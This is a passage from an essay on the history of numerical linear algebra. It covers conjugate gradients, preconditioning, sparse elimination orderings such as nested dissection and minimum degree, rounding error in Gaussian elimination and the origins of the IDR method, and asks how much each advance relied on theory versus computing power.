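### Theory first, then very small tests

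Saad (2019), in *Iterative Methods for Linear Systems of Equations*, attributes the surge of work on iterative methods in the 1950s partly to the development of computers. Hestenes worked with the Institute for Numerical Analysis in Los Angeles, part of the US National Bureau of Standards, which developed algorithms for the new machines. Stiefel had brought a computer built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse to ETH Zurich. The need for algorithms to run on the new computers helped direct their attention to linear systems.

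The idea behind conjugate gradients owed little to computing. NIST's *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, a short history by Dianne O'Leary, says that Hestenes found a way to construct sets of conjugate vectors in 1936, but a Harvard professor told him it was too obvious to publish. One experimental result did contribute. Hestenes's colleague Forsythe had found steepest descent discouraging in practice. Stiefel reached the same method independently, from a background in relaxation and continued fractions.

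The order of events in Los Angeles is unusually clear. Golub and O'Leary found no mention of conjugate gradients in the institute's quarterly reports before the summer of 1951. Hestenes described the method in a report dated 2 July 1951, and Forsythe and Marvin Stein began experimenting with it the following quarter.

The computers of the time could run only tiny tests. The institute's computer, the SWAC, had 256 words of memory. By 1952 the largest system solved with the method had 106 equations. Stiefel also calculated the stresses in a dam, with 139 unknowns, which took 100 hours on the relay calculator in Zurich. On a machine a thousand times slower, that run would have taken 11 years. The dam calculation was thus already close to the limit of what was feasible, but testing the algorithm took much less computing, since one of the published examples had only four unknowns.

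### Twenty years as a poor direct method

Rounding error makes the computed directions gradually lose their conjugacy, so the method is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer in n steps. The table gives some early results, taken from the histories by Golub and O'Leary, Saad and van der Vorst, and NIST.

| Test | Unknowns | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial system, largest eigenvalue 4.9 times the smallest (1952) | 12 | 11 |
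| Artificial system, ratio 100 (1952) | 12 | 15 |
| Difference equations on the Zuse machine (1952) | 106 | 90 |
| Biharmonic equation, which describes the bending of a plate (1959) | 64 | a few hundred |
| One-dimensional chain of points (1960) | 50 | 50 |
| Two-dimensional grid (1960) | 361 | 46 |

In a third artificial system with 12 unknowns, where the ratio was 5,000, the institute's staff had found no good answer by the time they reported the results. They blamed the machine's fixed decimal point, which left too few digits for some numbers.

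People judged these results by the standard of a direct method. Gaussian elimination finishes after a fixed amount of work, whereas conjugate gradients might need several times n steps. R. K. Livesley tried the method on structural engineering problems in 1960. Each step required reading the whole matrix from tape, and after n steps the answer was often worse than the starting guess, so Livesley went back to elimination. A standard collection of programs still presented conjugate gradients as a direct method that saved memory, with a warning that it could need three to five times n steps. The widely used 1970s software library LINPACK did not include it.

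By contrast, Werner Frank's grid problem, in the last row of the table, took only 46 steps for 361 unknowns, about an eighth of n. But Frank also reported slow convergence on the chain of 50 points, which has the least favourable eigenvalues for conjugate gradients. Information moves only one point per step, so it needs about 50 steps to cross the chain but only about 19 to cross the grid. The choice of test problem, rather than a lack of computing power, made the method look slow. At about 20 operations per unknown per step, the grid test would have taken half a minute on a machine that performs 10,000 operations per second.

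The conjugate gradient method remained in use in the 1960s. NIST describes it as going into eclipse because simple implementations failed on the larger problems people were attempting, but Golub and O'Leary list users in chemistry, lens design, control engineering and oceanography. Numerical analysts, unlike these users, remained dissatisfied with both the method's speed and their understanding of it.

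### The condition number

A better understanding came from asking how quickly the error falls, instead of when the method finishes. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. After m steps of conjugate gradients in exact arithmetic,

error ≤ 2 × ((√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1))^m × starting error,

where the size of an error E is √(EᵀAE).

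The proof uses the fact that the error after m steps is P(A) times the starting error, where P is a polynomial of degree m with P(0) = 1. Conjugate gradients finds the polynomial that makes the error smallest, so any other such polynomial gives an upper bound. Chebyshev polynomials stay small over a whole interval, and using them gives the formula above. Shmuel Kaniel published bounds of this kind in 1966.

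Suppose we want to reduce the error by a factor of a million. If κ = 10,000, the fraction in the bound is 99/101, and 726 steps are enough. If κ = 100, the fraction is 9/11, and 73 steps are enough. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to √κ, and the bound does not depend on n.

For the Poisson problem κ itself grows in proportion to n, which gives the following numbers of steps.

| Grid | Unknowns | Steps sufficient for a millionfold reduction | Steps as a share of n |
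|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 467 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,623 | 0.5% |

Stopping conjugate gradients early saved perhaps half the work with the hundred or so unknowns that Hestenes and Stiefel could handle, but it saves more than 99% with a million unknowns. The advantage of treating the method as iterative depends strongly on the size of the problem, and in 1952 there was little reason to notice it.

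### What changed in the 1970s

In 1971 John Reid published a study of conjugate gradients on large sparse systems. He recommended it as an iterative method for well-conditioned problems, where it needs far fewer than n steps, and compared the storage, operation counts and stability of several versions of the formulas. Golub and O'Leary call the paper a catalyst for much of the work that followed.

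More powerful machines cannot fully explain the revival. Programs were already solving systems of 20,000 equations in 1960, and at that size √n steps are far fewer than n. Frank's measurements that year also showed that the method's value could be demonstrated without a 1970s machine. Golub and O'Leary date its wide use to the mid-1970s and say that vector computers and very large memories arrived shortly afterwards.

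Conjugate gradients probably caught on late partly because it competed with over-relaxation. On the grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, over-relaxation with the best factor needs about 2,200 sweeps to reduce the error a millionfold, and each sweep takes less arithmetic than a step of conjugate gradients. Users who could estimate the factor well had little to gain by switching. Conjugate gradients needs no such estimate, which matters more on irregular problems. But it became clearly faster only when people combined it with good preconditioners.

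Kaniel's theory, published five years before Reid's paper, explained why the size of a system matters less than its eigenvalues. But for about twenty years, people relied on conjugate gradients because it worked in their runs, without a satisfactory explanation of how rounding error affected it. Anne Greenbaum and Zdeněk Strakoš provided one in the early 1990s. They showed that the method with rounding behaves like the exact method applied to a larger system whose eigenvalues lie in tight clusters, so rounding delays convergence but does not prevent an accurate answer.

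Hardware seems to have contributed mainly through demand. As problems grew, elimination required a lot of computing and saving steps became valuable, whereas the theory and the decisive tests required little computing.

### Preconditioning

If the number of steps depends on κ, one can try to reduce κ by using a preconditioner M that resembles A to form an equivalent system. The program applies conjugate gradients to a version of the system in which M⁻¹A replaces A, and each step requires one solve with M. If M were equal to A, one step would be enough, but that step would require solving the original system. Reducing κ from 10,000 to 100 cuts the steps from 726 to 73, so even if each step takes twice as long, the program finishes in about a fifth of the time.

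Hestenes and Stiefel discussed preconditioning in 1952, when they introduced conjugate gradients, and Lamberto Cesari had already used a polynomial in the matrix A to speed up a simpler iteration in 1937. The difficulty was finding a good preconditioner M. In a test published in 1959, Theo Ginsburg used a polynomial of degree ten and needed only about ten steps for 70 unknowns. But each application of the polynomial took about ten multiplications by A, roughly 100 in total, so the low step count understated the work. In 1963, Eugene Wachspress obtained a very efficient method by using the alternating direction method as the preconditioner.

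### Incomplete factorisation

The most successful preconditioners of the 1970s came from elimination. For a symmetric matrix A with positive eigenvalues, elimination amounts to computing the Cholesky factorisation A = LLᵀ, where L has non-zero entries only on and below the diagonal. Once a program has L, it can solve the system by substituting values one at a time. But L has many more non-zero entries than A. On the grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, eliminating row by row produces about a billion of them.

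An incomplete Cholesky factorisation follows the same steps but discards every entry that would appear where A has a zero. L then has at most three nonzero entries per row, about three million in all, and solving a system with LLᵀ takes about as much work as multiplying by A.

On a grid of 2 by 2 interior points, which is small enough to check by hand, removing u₁ creates a new link of −0.25 between points 2 and 3. This is the only entry the incomplete factorisation discards. The condition number falls from 3 to 1.16, so the bound on the error shrinks 28-fold per step instead of about fourfold. Larger grids lose more entries, and the improvement is smaller.

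Richard Varga had proposed such a factorisation in 1960 for a different iteration. *An iterative solution method for linear systems of which the coefficient matrix...* (Meijerink and van der Vorst, 1977) combined a general form of it with conjugate gradients for symmetric M-matrices. An M-matrix, such as the Poisson matrix, has no positive entries off the diagonal, and its inverse has no negative entries.

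They proved that the incomplete factorisation always exists for an M-matrix, whichever off-diagonal entries the program discards. Each stage of elimination divides by a diagonal entry, called the pivot, and breaks down if the pivot is zero. Eliminating an unknown from an M-matrix leaves a smaller M-matrix, and replacing a negative off-diagonal entry with zero keeps it an M-matrix. Every stage therefore works on an M-matrix, whose pivots are positive, so elimination never breaks down.

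A well-known example with four unknowns shows why the condition matters:

```
 3 -2  0  2
-2  3 -2  0
 0 -2  3 -2
 2  0 -2  3
```

All four eigenvalues are positive, so ordinary elimination works. But two of the off-diagonal entries are positive, so the matrix is not an M-matrix, and the incomplete factorisation gives the pivots 3, 1.67, 0.6 and −5. The negative pivot means that M is not positive definite, so the theory of conjugate gradients does not apply. The theorem covered only M-matrices, so users with other matrices had to run the factorisation to find out whether it worked.

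The modified form, which Ivar Gustafsson generalised in 1978, adds each discarded entry to the diagonal of its row. A smooth error has nearly equal values at neighbouring points, so moving an entry to the diagonal hardly changes the matrix's product with that error. M therefore approximates A best on smooth errors, which conjugate gradients is slow to remove. Quadrupling the number of grid points along each side roughly quadruples the number of steps with the plain factorisation but only doubles it with the modified one.

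On the 2 by 2 grid, the condition number is 1.14 with the modified form and 1.16 with the plain form. A single test on such a small grid would give almost no reason to prefer either, though tests at several sizes would show the trend. The theory came first anyway. In 1968, a decade before Gustafsson's paper, Todd Dupont, Richard Kendall and Henry Rachford used the same correction to the diagonal with an iteration based on Chebyshev polynomials, and proved that the work in two dimensions grows as h^(−5/2), or n^1.25.

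### Choosing a preconditioner by trial

Theory offers much less guidance outside these favourable classes of matrices. In 2000, Saad and van der Vorst called the number of variations on incomplete factorisation "truly astounding". Some programs keep new entries according to the order in which elimination creates them, others keep those above a certain size, and users have to choose a threshold in both cases. Discarding small entries usually gives a better preconditioner than discarding large ones, but not always, and Saad and van der Vorst described the relation between the size of the discarded entries and the number of steps as far from understood. An incomplete factorisation can be close to A and still work badly if solving with its factors greatly magnifies errors.

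The order in which a program numbers the unknowns also affects the result. Experiments by Horst Simon, and by Iain Duff and Gérard Meurant, suggested that the reorderings used for elimination did not generally help incomplete factorisation. Later experiments with other reorderings and other rules for discarding entries found clear benefits in some cases. The earlier conclusion was correct for the combinations tested in the earlier experiments, but no theory showed how far it extended.

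Theory has also promoted methods that later disappointed. Polynomial preconditioners became popular in the 1980s because they have an elegant theory and suit parallel machines, but they performed unconvincingly against the alternatives, and by 2000 interest had almost vanished. By contrast, sparse approximate inverses, which approximate A⁻¹ directly by a sparse matrix, gained interest slowly. Researchers proposed them in the late 1970s but took them seriously only when massively parallel computers arrived. After initial scepticism, they found that these preconditioners could compete even on ordinary machines.

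There is a mathematical reason why trial and error is hard to avoid for nonsymmetric matrices. The standard method for these systems is GMRES, published by Saad and Martin Schultz in 1986, which minimizes the residual at each step. Greenbaum and colleagues later proved that essentially any pattern of convergence can occur with any given set of eigenvalues. GMRES may converge quickly for one matrix but make almost no progress until the last step for another with the same eigenvalues. Nothing as simple as the condition number can therefore predict how well a preconditioner will work.

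Many simulations solve thousands of similar systems, for example one for each time step, so the trials can be a small part of the total computation. If a simulation involves 10,000 solves, testing 20 settings on one typical system adds about 0.2%, provided that the user stops the slow ones early. Someone who needs to solve only one very large system has to test on a smaller version of the problem, where an improvement that grows with problem size, like Gustafsson's, may be hard to see.

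## The record of sparse elimination

Incomplete factorisations discard most of the fill-in, the new non-zero entries that elimination creates. A sparse direct method has to keep it, because the method gets the answer in one pass and has no later iterations to correct a bad approximation. Its speed therefore depends on creating little fill-in, which depends on the order in which it eliminates the unknowns.

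### The order of elimination

Suppose four unknowns each link to a fifth, the hub, but not to one another. The two patterns below show the same system with the unknowns numbered differently. An x marks a non-zero entry.

```
hub first      hub last
x x x x x      x . . . x
x x . . .      . x . . x
x . x . .      . . x . x
x . . x .      . . . x x
x . . . x      x x x x x
```

With the hub first, the first equation contains all five unknowns. Using it to remove u₁ from the other four equations puts u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅ into each of them, so all 12 zeros fill in. With the hub last, the first equation contains only u₁ and u₅. Using it to remove u₁ from the last equation changes the coefficient of u₅ there, which was already non-zero. The remaining steps work the same way, so no zeros fill in.

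George (1973), in *Nested Dissection of a Regular Finite Element Mesh*, credits Donald Rose with the result that eliminating an unknown linked to v others takes v(v + 3)/2 multiplications and divisions. By this formula, an arrow with 1,000 unknowns takes about 2,000 operations with the hub last and 167 million with the hub first. A poor order can also fill most of the zeros in a less regular matrix. In *Lecture 10* of a course on power systems, Overbye (2019) shows a 7 by 7 matrix with 18 zeros. Elimination fills 16 of them in one order and none in another.

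A graph can represent the same process. Each unknown is a node, and two nodes are linked if the off-diagonal coefficient that couples them is non-zero. Eliminating an unknown removes its node and links all its remaining neighbours to each other, as Parter pointed out in 1961. Each new link is fill-in. The neighbours then form what Rose later called a clique, a set of nodes that are all linked to each other.

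Because the graph depends only on where the non-zeros are, a program can work out how much fill-in an ordering creates without doing the arithmetic. *A survey of direct methods for sparse linear systems*, by Davis, Rajamanickam and Sid-Lakhdar (2016), notes that the computation needed for this symbolic analysis grows more slowly with problem size than that needed for the numerical factorisation. Researchers can therefore test an ordering with less computation than they would need to use it.

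### People with problems too large for their machines

In the 1950s, the economist Harry Markowitz worked at the RAND Corporation, where he and Alan Manne modelled whole industries using linear programming, which finds the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints. Their models were too large for general-purpose programs, which could handle about 200 equations. In Yost (2002), *An Interview with Harry M. Markowitz*, he recalls noticing that the matrices were mostly zeros and that a person who chose the pivots well could solve such a system by hand. He then wondered whether a computer could do the same.

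Markowitz (1957), in *The Elimination form of the Inverse and its Application to Linear Programming*, gives an oil refinery as an example of a sparse system. Every item in it may depend indirectly on every other, but each process uses only a few items. His rule is to pivot on the non-zero entry with the smallest (r − 1)(c − 1), where r and c are the numbers of non-zeros in its row and column. This product is the largest number of new non-zeros that the step could create.

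Markowitz needed little computing to find the rule, but implementing it took a lot of programming. William Orchard-Hays, who wrote the code, told him it was the hardest program he had ever had to write. The mathematical justification came in 1970, when *Some results on sparse matrices* proved that the product form of the inverse, the usual alternative in linear programming, always has more non-zeros than the elimination form that Markowitz used. Several commercial packages adopted his pivot rule, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*.

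William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration in Oregon, arrived at similar methods without knowing of Markowitz's paper. In a power network, each station or junction, called a bus, connects to only a few others, so the equations for the voltages are very sparse. Tinney writes in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979) that his group had effective methods by 1961. *Techniques for Exploiting the Sparsity of the Network Admittance Matrix* (Sato and Tinney, 1963) described how to find a good sequence of operations once and store it for reuse, and supported this with results from actual programs. The paper went unnoticed, and recognition came only after Tinney and John Walker's 1967 paper and a 1968 IBM symposium.

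The neglect puzzled Tinney, since the methods were 10 to 100 or more times faster and the idea "should have been self-evident to a village idiot". He observed that problem solvers, not mathematicians, had pioneered it. A discouraging constant in multigrid's proof could explain the delay in its adoption. The most likely explanation for the neglect of sparse elimination is that few people yet had systems that were both large and irregular. That was changing by 1970, when *Sparsity-Directed Decomposition for Gaussian Elimination on Matrices* (Ogbuobiri, Tinney and Walker, 1970) reported that power engineers commonly met matrices with 2,000 or more rows. Storing one in full took eight million numbers, because the entries were complex, and only about six thousand of them were non-zero.

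Tinney and Walker's paper gave three ways to choose an order:

1. Sort the nodes once, by how many links each has at the start.
2. At each step eliminate the node with the fewest links at that moment, counting the fill-in so far.
3. At each step eliminate the node that would create the least fill-in.

Ogbuobiri and his co-authors compared these schemes largely by reasoning about tiny networks. The smallest network on which a scheme could fail to find the best order had five nodes for scheme 1, six for scheme 2 and nine for scheme 3. Scheme 3 was the most reliable but the slowest, because it tries every candidate at every step, and they recommended scheme 2 as the best compromise. They also wrote a program to find the best order exactly. It took 19 seconds on a CDC 6400 for a real network of 128 nodes, and they did not consider it practical beyond about 200 nodes.

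Power engineers still use scheme 2. Overbye reports that on a network of 62,605 buses, it adds 201,546 entries to the original 228,513. A full matrix of that size would have 3.9 billion entries.

### Nested dissection

Alan George, who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, found an ordering for regular grids in a different way. In a square grid of √n by √n points, the middle row and middle column form a cross that separates the grid into quarters. No link joins points in different quarters, so eliminating points in one quarter creates no fill-in in another while the cross remains. George therefore placed the cross last in the ordering. He then divided each quarter with a smaller cross, which he placed just before the large one, and continued until only single points were left. The mathematician Garrett Birkhoff suggested the name nested dissection.

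The operation count follows from the sizes of the crosses. Eliminating the largest cross takes about 0.96n^1.5 multiplications. Each level down has four times as many crosses, but they are half as long and each takes about an eighth of the work. Each level therefore takes about half the work of the level above, and the sum stays proportional to n^1.5. The smaller crosses also have neighbours on the lines that surround them, which raises George's total to about 9.5n^1.5. If the grid is numbered row by row instead, elimination takes about n²/2 multiplications.

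The first four rows of this table are George's counts for a grid in which each node links to its eight nearest neighbours. The last row follows from his formula.

| Unknowns | Multiplications, row by row | Multiplications, nested dissection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 504 | 376 | 1.3 |
| 81 | 4,496 | 3,172 | 1.4 |
| 289 | 50,336 | 28,664 | 1.8 |
| 1,089 | 669,792 | 257,036 | 2.6 |
| 1,050,625 | about 550 billion | about 10 billion | 55 |

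The improvement depends strongly on scale. Someone who tried the ordering on 81 unknowns would have saved less than a third of the work, and might well have decided that the extra programming wasn't worth it. George could count the operations exactly for a grid of any size, so he did not have to extrapolate from small runs. His first, crude argument gave constants he called "discouragingly large", much as Fedorenko's proof had for multigrid, but he then calculated the true ones. The algebra was tedious, so he had a computer do it using ALTRAN, a symbolic algebra system. The paper used computing only for this algebra, not for experiments.

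George also proved that no ordering can do much better. In any ordering, some row or column is the first to be completely eliminated. If it is a row, its nodes now lie inside one connected region of eliminated nodes, and every column still has at least one node left. Each column therefore contains a surviving node on the border of the region. There are about √n columns, so at least about that many surviving nodes border the region, and they are all linked to one another. Eliminating a clique of that size alone takes more than n^1.5/6 multiplications. Alan Hoffman, Michael Martin and Rose proved a similar bound, in the same issue of the journal, for grids where each node has only four neighbours.

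The argument undermined the popular rule of thumb of keeping the non-zeros in a narrow band around the diagonal and estimating the work from the width of the band. By that measure, every ordering of the grid needs on the order of n² operations, and nested dissection, which has a very wide band, looks terrible. The rule had led people to assume that direct methods could not compete with the better iterative ones on such grids, and George suggested making the comparison again. His ordering is less impressive in three dimensions, where the work grows as n² and the storage as n^(4/3), and he could not prove that these rates were the best possible.

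Most engineering problems don't come on a square grid, so the program has to find its own separators, the sets of nodes whose removal splits the graph in two. *The analysis of a nested dissection algorithm* (1987) traces how methods for doing this developed. A working program came slightly before the theorem. In 1978, George and Joseph Liu published a program that found separators by a heuristic, a rule that usually works but isn't guaranteed to. A year later, Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan gave an algorithm for planar graphs, which can be drawn without links crossing. It removes at most √(8n) nodes and always leaves pieces with no more than two thirds of the nodes each. With Rose, they used this result the same year to extend the n^1.5 operation count from square grids to all planar graphs.

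### Minimum degree and the matrix collections

Tinney's scheme 2 became known as the minimum-degree algorithm. A node's degree is its number of links. The algorithm is greedy, choosing each node by its current degree alone, and this can create avoidable fill-in. Suppose a graph has two cliques of four nodes each, and a ninth node with one link to each clique. The ninth node has only two links, fewer than any other, so the algorithm eliminates it first and creates a link between the cliques. Eliminating the cliques first, starting with the nodes not linked to the ninth, would have created no fill-in.

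One extra link does no harm, but similar mistakes can add up on a large problem. On a regular grid, many nodes tie for the lowest degree, and an unlucky choice among them can make the work grow faster than n^1.5. Davis and colleagues explain that finding the order with the least fill-in is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large matrix. People had to test the heuristics on irregular matrices to find out how well they worked.

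Much of the work on minimum degree went into making the algorithm faster, because on large matrices a naive program could spend longer choosing the order than doing the elimination. Some of the improvements were mathematical. A clique of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 links, but a program can store it as a list of 1,000 names. George did the same on paper, drawing each clique as a single element of the grid without its links. Other improvements changed the rule. Liu's version from the 1980s eliminates several unconnected nodes before recounting anybody's links, and a version from the 1990s replaces the exact degree with an upper bound that is faster to compute. Either change could have produced much worse orderings, and no theorem ruled this out. Researchers became confident that it didn't happen by running the programs on many real matrices. *Sparse numerical linear algebra* (Duff, 1996), a survey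 of the field, still listed recent modifications to minimum degree more than thirty years after Tinney's first programs.

Those tests needed matrices that everyone could use. Iain Duff and John Reid published a set in 1979 that grew into the Harwell-Boeing collection, which Duff, Roger Grimes and John Lewis described in 1989. It held about 300 matrices from structural engineering, power networks, chemical plants and other applications. Timothy Davis built up its successor, the SuiteSparse collection, and described it with Yifan Hu in 2011. It has nearly 3,000 matrices. With these collections, two groups could compare orderings on the same systems, and an author could no longer pick only the examples that suited a new method. But a heuristic refined on one collection may do worse on kinds of matrices that collection doesn't contain.

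George's formula gives a rough estimate of the computing time for such a test. For a grid with 10,000 unknowns, which is larger than most of the Harwell-Boeing matrices, nested dissection takes about 9 million multiplications and as many additions. A late-1980s workstation that performed a million operations per second would have needed about 18 seconds, or an hour and a half to factorise 300 such matrices. Three-dimensional structures take longer, but a researcher who only wanted to compare fill-in could skip the arithmetic.

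The tests therefore took little computation, even though many of the matrices came from real applications at full size and a single test was about as large as a single production solve. A test needs one factorisation or none, whereas an engineering program often solves systems with the same pattern hundreds or thousands of times. Sato and Tinney had such repeated solves in mind when they stored the sequence of operations.

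Even after decades, neither nested dissection nor minimum degree has replaced the other. Nested dissection usually does better on large square grids, and minimum degree on long, thin ones. *Summary of available software for sparse direct methods* (Davis, 2006) has separate columns for the two families of orderings in its table of solvers, since a user may want either.

### Methods shaped by hardware

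Operation counts became a poorer guide to running time as processor speed grew faster than memory speed. *The Evolution of Mathematical Software* (Dongarra, 2022) reports that the number of operations a processor can do in the time it takes to read one number from memory has grown by 15% to 30% a year for decades. At 20% a year, the number grows by a factor of about six every ten years. Memory access badly slows a straightforward sparse program because the program has to look up where each non-zero is before fetching it, and consecutive entries may be far apart in memory.

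Dense matrices don't have this problem. Multiplying two dense 100-by-100 blocks means reading 20,000 numbers and doing a million multiplications, so the processor can use each number 100 times after reading it once. Vector computers, which appeared in the 1970s, were also fastest on long runs of adjacent numbers. To make sparse elimination fast on such machines, programmers had to find dense blocks within the computation.

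In the graph view, elimination creates cliques, and a clique is a dense block of the matrix. A supernodal method finds neighbouring columns of the factor with the same or nearly the same pattern of non-zeros and processes them as one block. The final cross in nested dissection produces large blocks of this kind.

Frontal methods, which are older, keep only the part of the matrix that is currently being eliminated, as a dense block called the front. Rows enter the front when elimination reaches them and leave when it is done with them. The rest of the matrix could stay on tape or disk, which suited machines with little memory. In 1983 Duff and Reid generalised the idea to the multifrontal method, which uses many fronts arranged in a tree. In nested dissection, for example, each quarter of the grid can have its own front. After eliminating the inside of a quarter, the program passes the remaining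 dense block, which covers the nodes on the border, to the front that handles the cross. The quarters don't depend on each other, so different processors can work on them at the same time.

Duff wrote that by 1996 most direct solvers used supernodal or multifrontal methods. Solver design continued to depend on hardware. Duff and Reid redesigned a solver for unsymmetric matrices so that it switches to dense processing once the remaining matrix has filled in enough, which let it use standard routines tuned for each machine. In *An out-of-core sparse Cholesky solver*, Reid and Scott returned to the older problem of memory use, which they call the main weakness of direct methods. They wrote a multifrontal program that keeps its data on disk.

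None of this reduces the number of operations. Merging columns whose patterns differ slightly even increases it, because the program then does arithmetic on some zeros. The multifrontal method made solvers much faster, but it hardly counts as algorithmic progress when that is defined as fewer operations for the same result. It also depended on hardware in a way that none of the four routes quite describes. The kind of machine people had mattered much more than how many experiments they could run on it. Someone who knew that memory was slow could work out on paper that dense blocks would help, but had to time the program on the machine to choose the block size or decide how many extra zeros to accept.

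### Proof, testing and need

The exponents were established by proof. George's operation count and lower bound show how the work grows on a square grid, and Lipton, Rose and Tarjan proved the upper bound for planar graphs. But George's count of 9.5n^1.5 is 57 times the n^1.5/6 that he proved unavoidable, and there is no comparable theory for irregular matrices in general. Testing was the only way to make progress on the constant factor and on irregular matrices, and the minimum-degree programs and the choice between orderings come almost entirely from it. The founding idea of storing and processing only the non-zeros came from need rather than from proof or testing, as Markowitz and Tinney had large problems and little computing power.

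Modern solvers still combine all of this. *State-of-The-Art Sparse Direct Solvers* (Bollhöfer, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) describes solvers for circuit simulation that first reorder the matrix with graph algorithms, then look for dense blocks and divide them among processors.

If computers had been a thousand times slower, George's theorem would have been no harder to prove, and Markowitz would have had even more reason to avoid working with zeros. Slower computers would have hindered the refinement of minimum degree most. One pass through 300 matrices of 10,000 unknowns would have taken two months instead of an hour and a half. Researchers would have had to rely on smaller matrices and on counting fill-in without doing the arithmetic, and they might have missed some constant factors as a result. George would still have found the factor of 55 on a million unknowns, since he did so without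 running the method.

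## Methods that were discovered, rescued or tuned by running them

Alan George could calculate the savings from nested dissection on paper because operations can be counted in advance. Rounding errors are harder to predict, and in the 1940s the published theory greatly overestimated them for Gaussian elimination. People learned something important about elimination and several other methods by running them when the theory was wrong, missing or unused.

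### Rounding errors in elimination

A machine that keeps ten digits rounds the result of almost every operation. Eliminating n unknowns takes about n³/3 multiplications, or 333,000 for 100 unknowns, and most of them use numbers that earlier steps have already rounded. In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling published a bound that allowed the error to quadruple with every unknown eliminated. Guarding against that growth would have taken about 0.6 extra decimal digits per unknown, or 60 for 100 unknowns. Valentine Bargmann, Deane Montgomery and John von Neumann also expected elimination to be unstable, and in 1946 they recommended iterative methods for large systems.

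In the same year, the National Physical Laboratory near London received a system of 18 equations. James Wilkinson, Leslie Fox, Alan Turing and a colleague solved it by elimination on desk calculators. Hotelling's bound allowed the error to grow by a factor of 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, enough to destroy all ten digits they were working with. Wilkinson later recalled that Turing expected the attempt to fail. But their solution satisfied the original equations to within about 10⁻¹⁰, as closely as the exact solution rounded to ten decimals would have. In 1948 Fox, Wilkinson and Harry Huskey reported that errors had been small in systems with up to 20 unknowns, including some very sensitive to small changes in the coefficients.

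The calculation took about 18³/3, or 1,944, multiplications. At a minute each, one person could do them in 32 hours without an electronic computer.

Elimination can still go wrong if done carelessly. The equations 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 have a solution very close to x = 1, y = 1. Using the first equation to remove x from the second gives −9,999y = −9,998. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds both numbers to −10,000 and gets y = 1. The first equation then gives x = 0 instead of roughly 1. Swapping the equations before starting gives x = 1 and y = 1.

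The trouble comes from the large number 9,999, because rounding it loses the information in the original coefficients. The growth factor measures this effect. It is the largest entry that appears during elimination divided by the largest entry of the original matrix, and here it is about 10,000. Wilkinson's error analysis, published in 1961, showed why it matters. Wilkinson asked which system the computed answer solves exactly, and showed that this system differs from the original by a relative amount of at most

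(rounding error of one operation) × (growth factor) × (a modest power of n).

If the growth factor is small, elimination therefore does almost no more damage than rounding the coefficients would have done before the calculation began.

The usual precaution is partial pivoting, which means using the equation with the largest coefficient of the unknown being eliminated. The program then never multiplies an equation by more than 1 before subtracting it from another, so the largest entry can at most double at each step, and the growth factor is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹. Wilkinson gave a matrix that reaches this limit. With four unknowns, it is

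```
 1  0  0  1
-1  1  0  1
-1 -1  1  1
-1 -1 -1  1
```

Each step adds one row to all those below it, and the last column becomes 1, 2, 4, 8. With 60 unknowns the last entry would be about 6 × 10¹⁷, and sixteen-digit arithmetic would lose all accuracy. So growth with partial pivoting is exponential in the worst case, as the pessimists had feared. Yet Wilkinson wrote in the 1960s that he had never seen a matrix from a real application give a growth factor as large as 16.

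Only a very special matrix causes such growth. In Wilkinson's matrix, every multiplier has the largest size allowed, and every addition in the last column combines numbers of the same sign. In most matrices the multipliers are smaller and the signs vary, so many of the changes cancel. Simply moving the last column of Wilkinson's matrix to the front reduces the growth factor to 2, however many unknowns there are.

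Theorists took much longer to turn this into a theorem. In 1990 Lloyd Trefethen and Robert Schreiber found in experiments with random matrices that the average growth factor was about n^(2/3), or 100 for a thousand unknowns, which loses two digits of accuracy. Han Huang and Konstantin Tikhomirov proved in 2022 that for one standard kind of random matrix, growth faster than some fixed power of n is very unlikely. Real matrices aren't random, however, and in the 1990s Stephen Wright and Leslie Foster found realistic problems in which the growth is exponential.

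In 1947, von Neumann and Herman Goldstine published a much more favourable analysis of elimination for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, such as the Poisson matrix. The largest entry of such a matrix is on the diagonal, and elimination only subtracts from the diagonal, so the largest entry cannot grow. For other matrices, people trusted elimination because it kept working, and finding that out took somebody willing to spend a few days on a calculation that was expected to fail.

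### Induced dimension reduction

Peter Sonneveld, a numerical analyst at Delft University of Technology, found a new kind of solver by accident. In *A history of Krylov of product methods*, Sonneveld (2017) recalls revising an elementary course in about 1976 that included the secant method. This method solves one equation, f(x) = 0, by drawing a straight line through the last two points on the graph and moving to where the line crosses zero. Sonneveld wondered whether it could solve n equations with n unknowns, and tried to work that out before reading what others had done.

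Zemke (2009), in *On the genealogy of the IDR family*, reconstructs the next steps. The natural extension uses n + 1 trial points, but they crowd together as the method converges, which makes the calculation very sensitive to rounding. Sonneveld therefore kept n − 1 of the points fixed and updated only the other two. He tested this on a linear system whose solution is zero, using a constant matrix to imitate the effect of nonlinearity. The residual unexpectedly fell to zero at step 2n. Zemke reproduced the effect in exact arithmetic with five unknowns, where the size of the residual was 0.52 after nine steps and zero after ten.

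Sonneveld then removed everything from the calculation that the effect did not depend on. What remained was a rule for producing each vector from the previous two:

f_{k+1} = B(f_k − γ_k(f_k − f_{k−1})).

B can be almost any matrix, and γ_k is the number that makes the vector in the outer brackets perpendicular to a fixed vector p. A case with two unknowns shows why the process ends. Suppose B turns (a, b) into (a + b, a) and p is (1, 0). Then the first component of the vector in the outer brackets must be zero.

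| Step | Vector in the brackets | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | f₀ = (1, 2) |
| 1 | f₀ itself | f₁ = (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2.5) | f₂ = (2.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −5) | f₃ = (−5, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | f₄ = (0, 0) |

From step 2 onwards, the vector in the brackets lies on the vertical axis, and B moves it to the horizontal axis. Once f₂ and f₃ both lie on the horizontal axis, their only combination with a zero first component is the zero vector.

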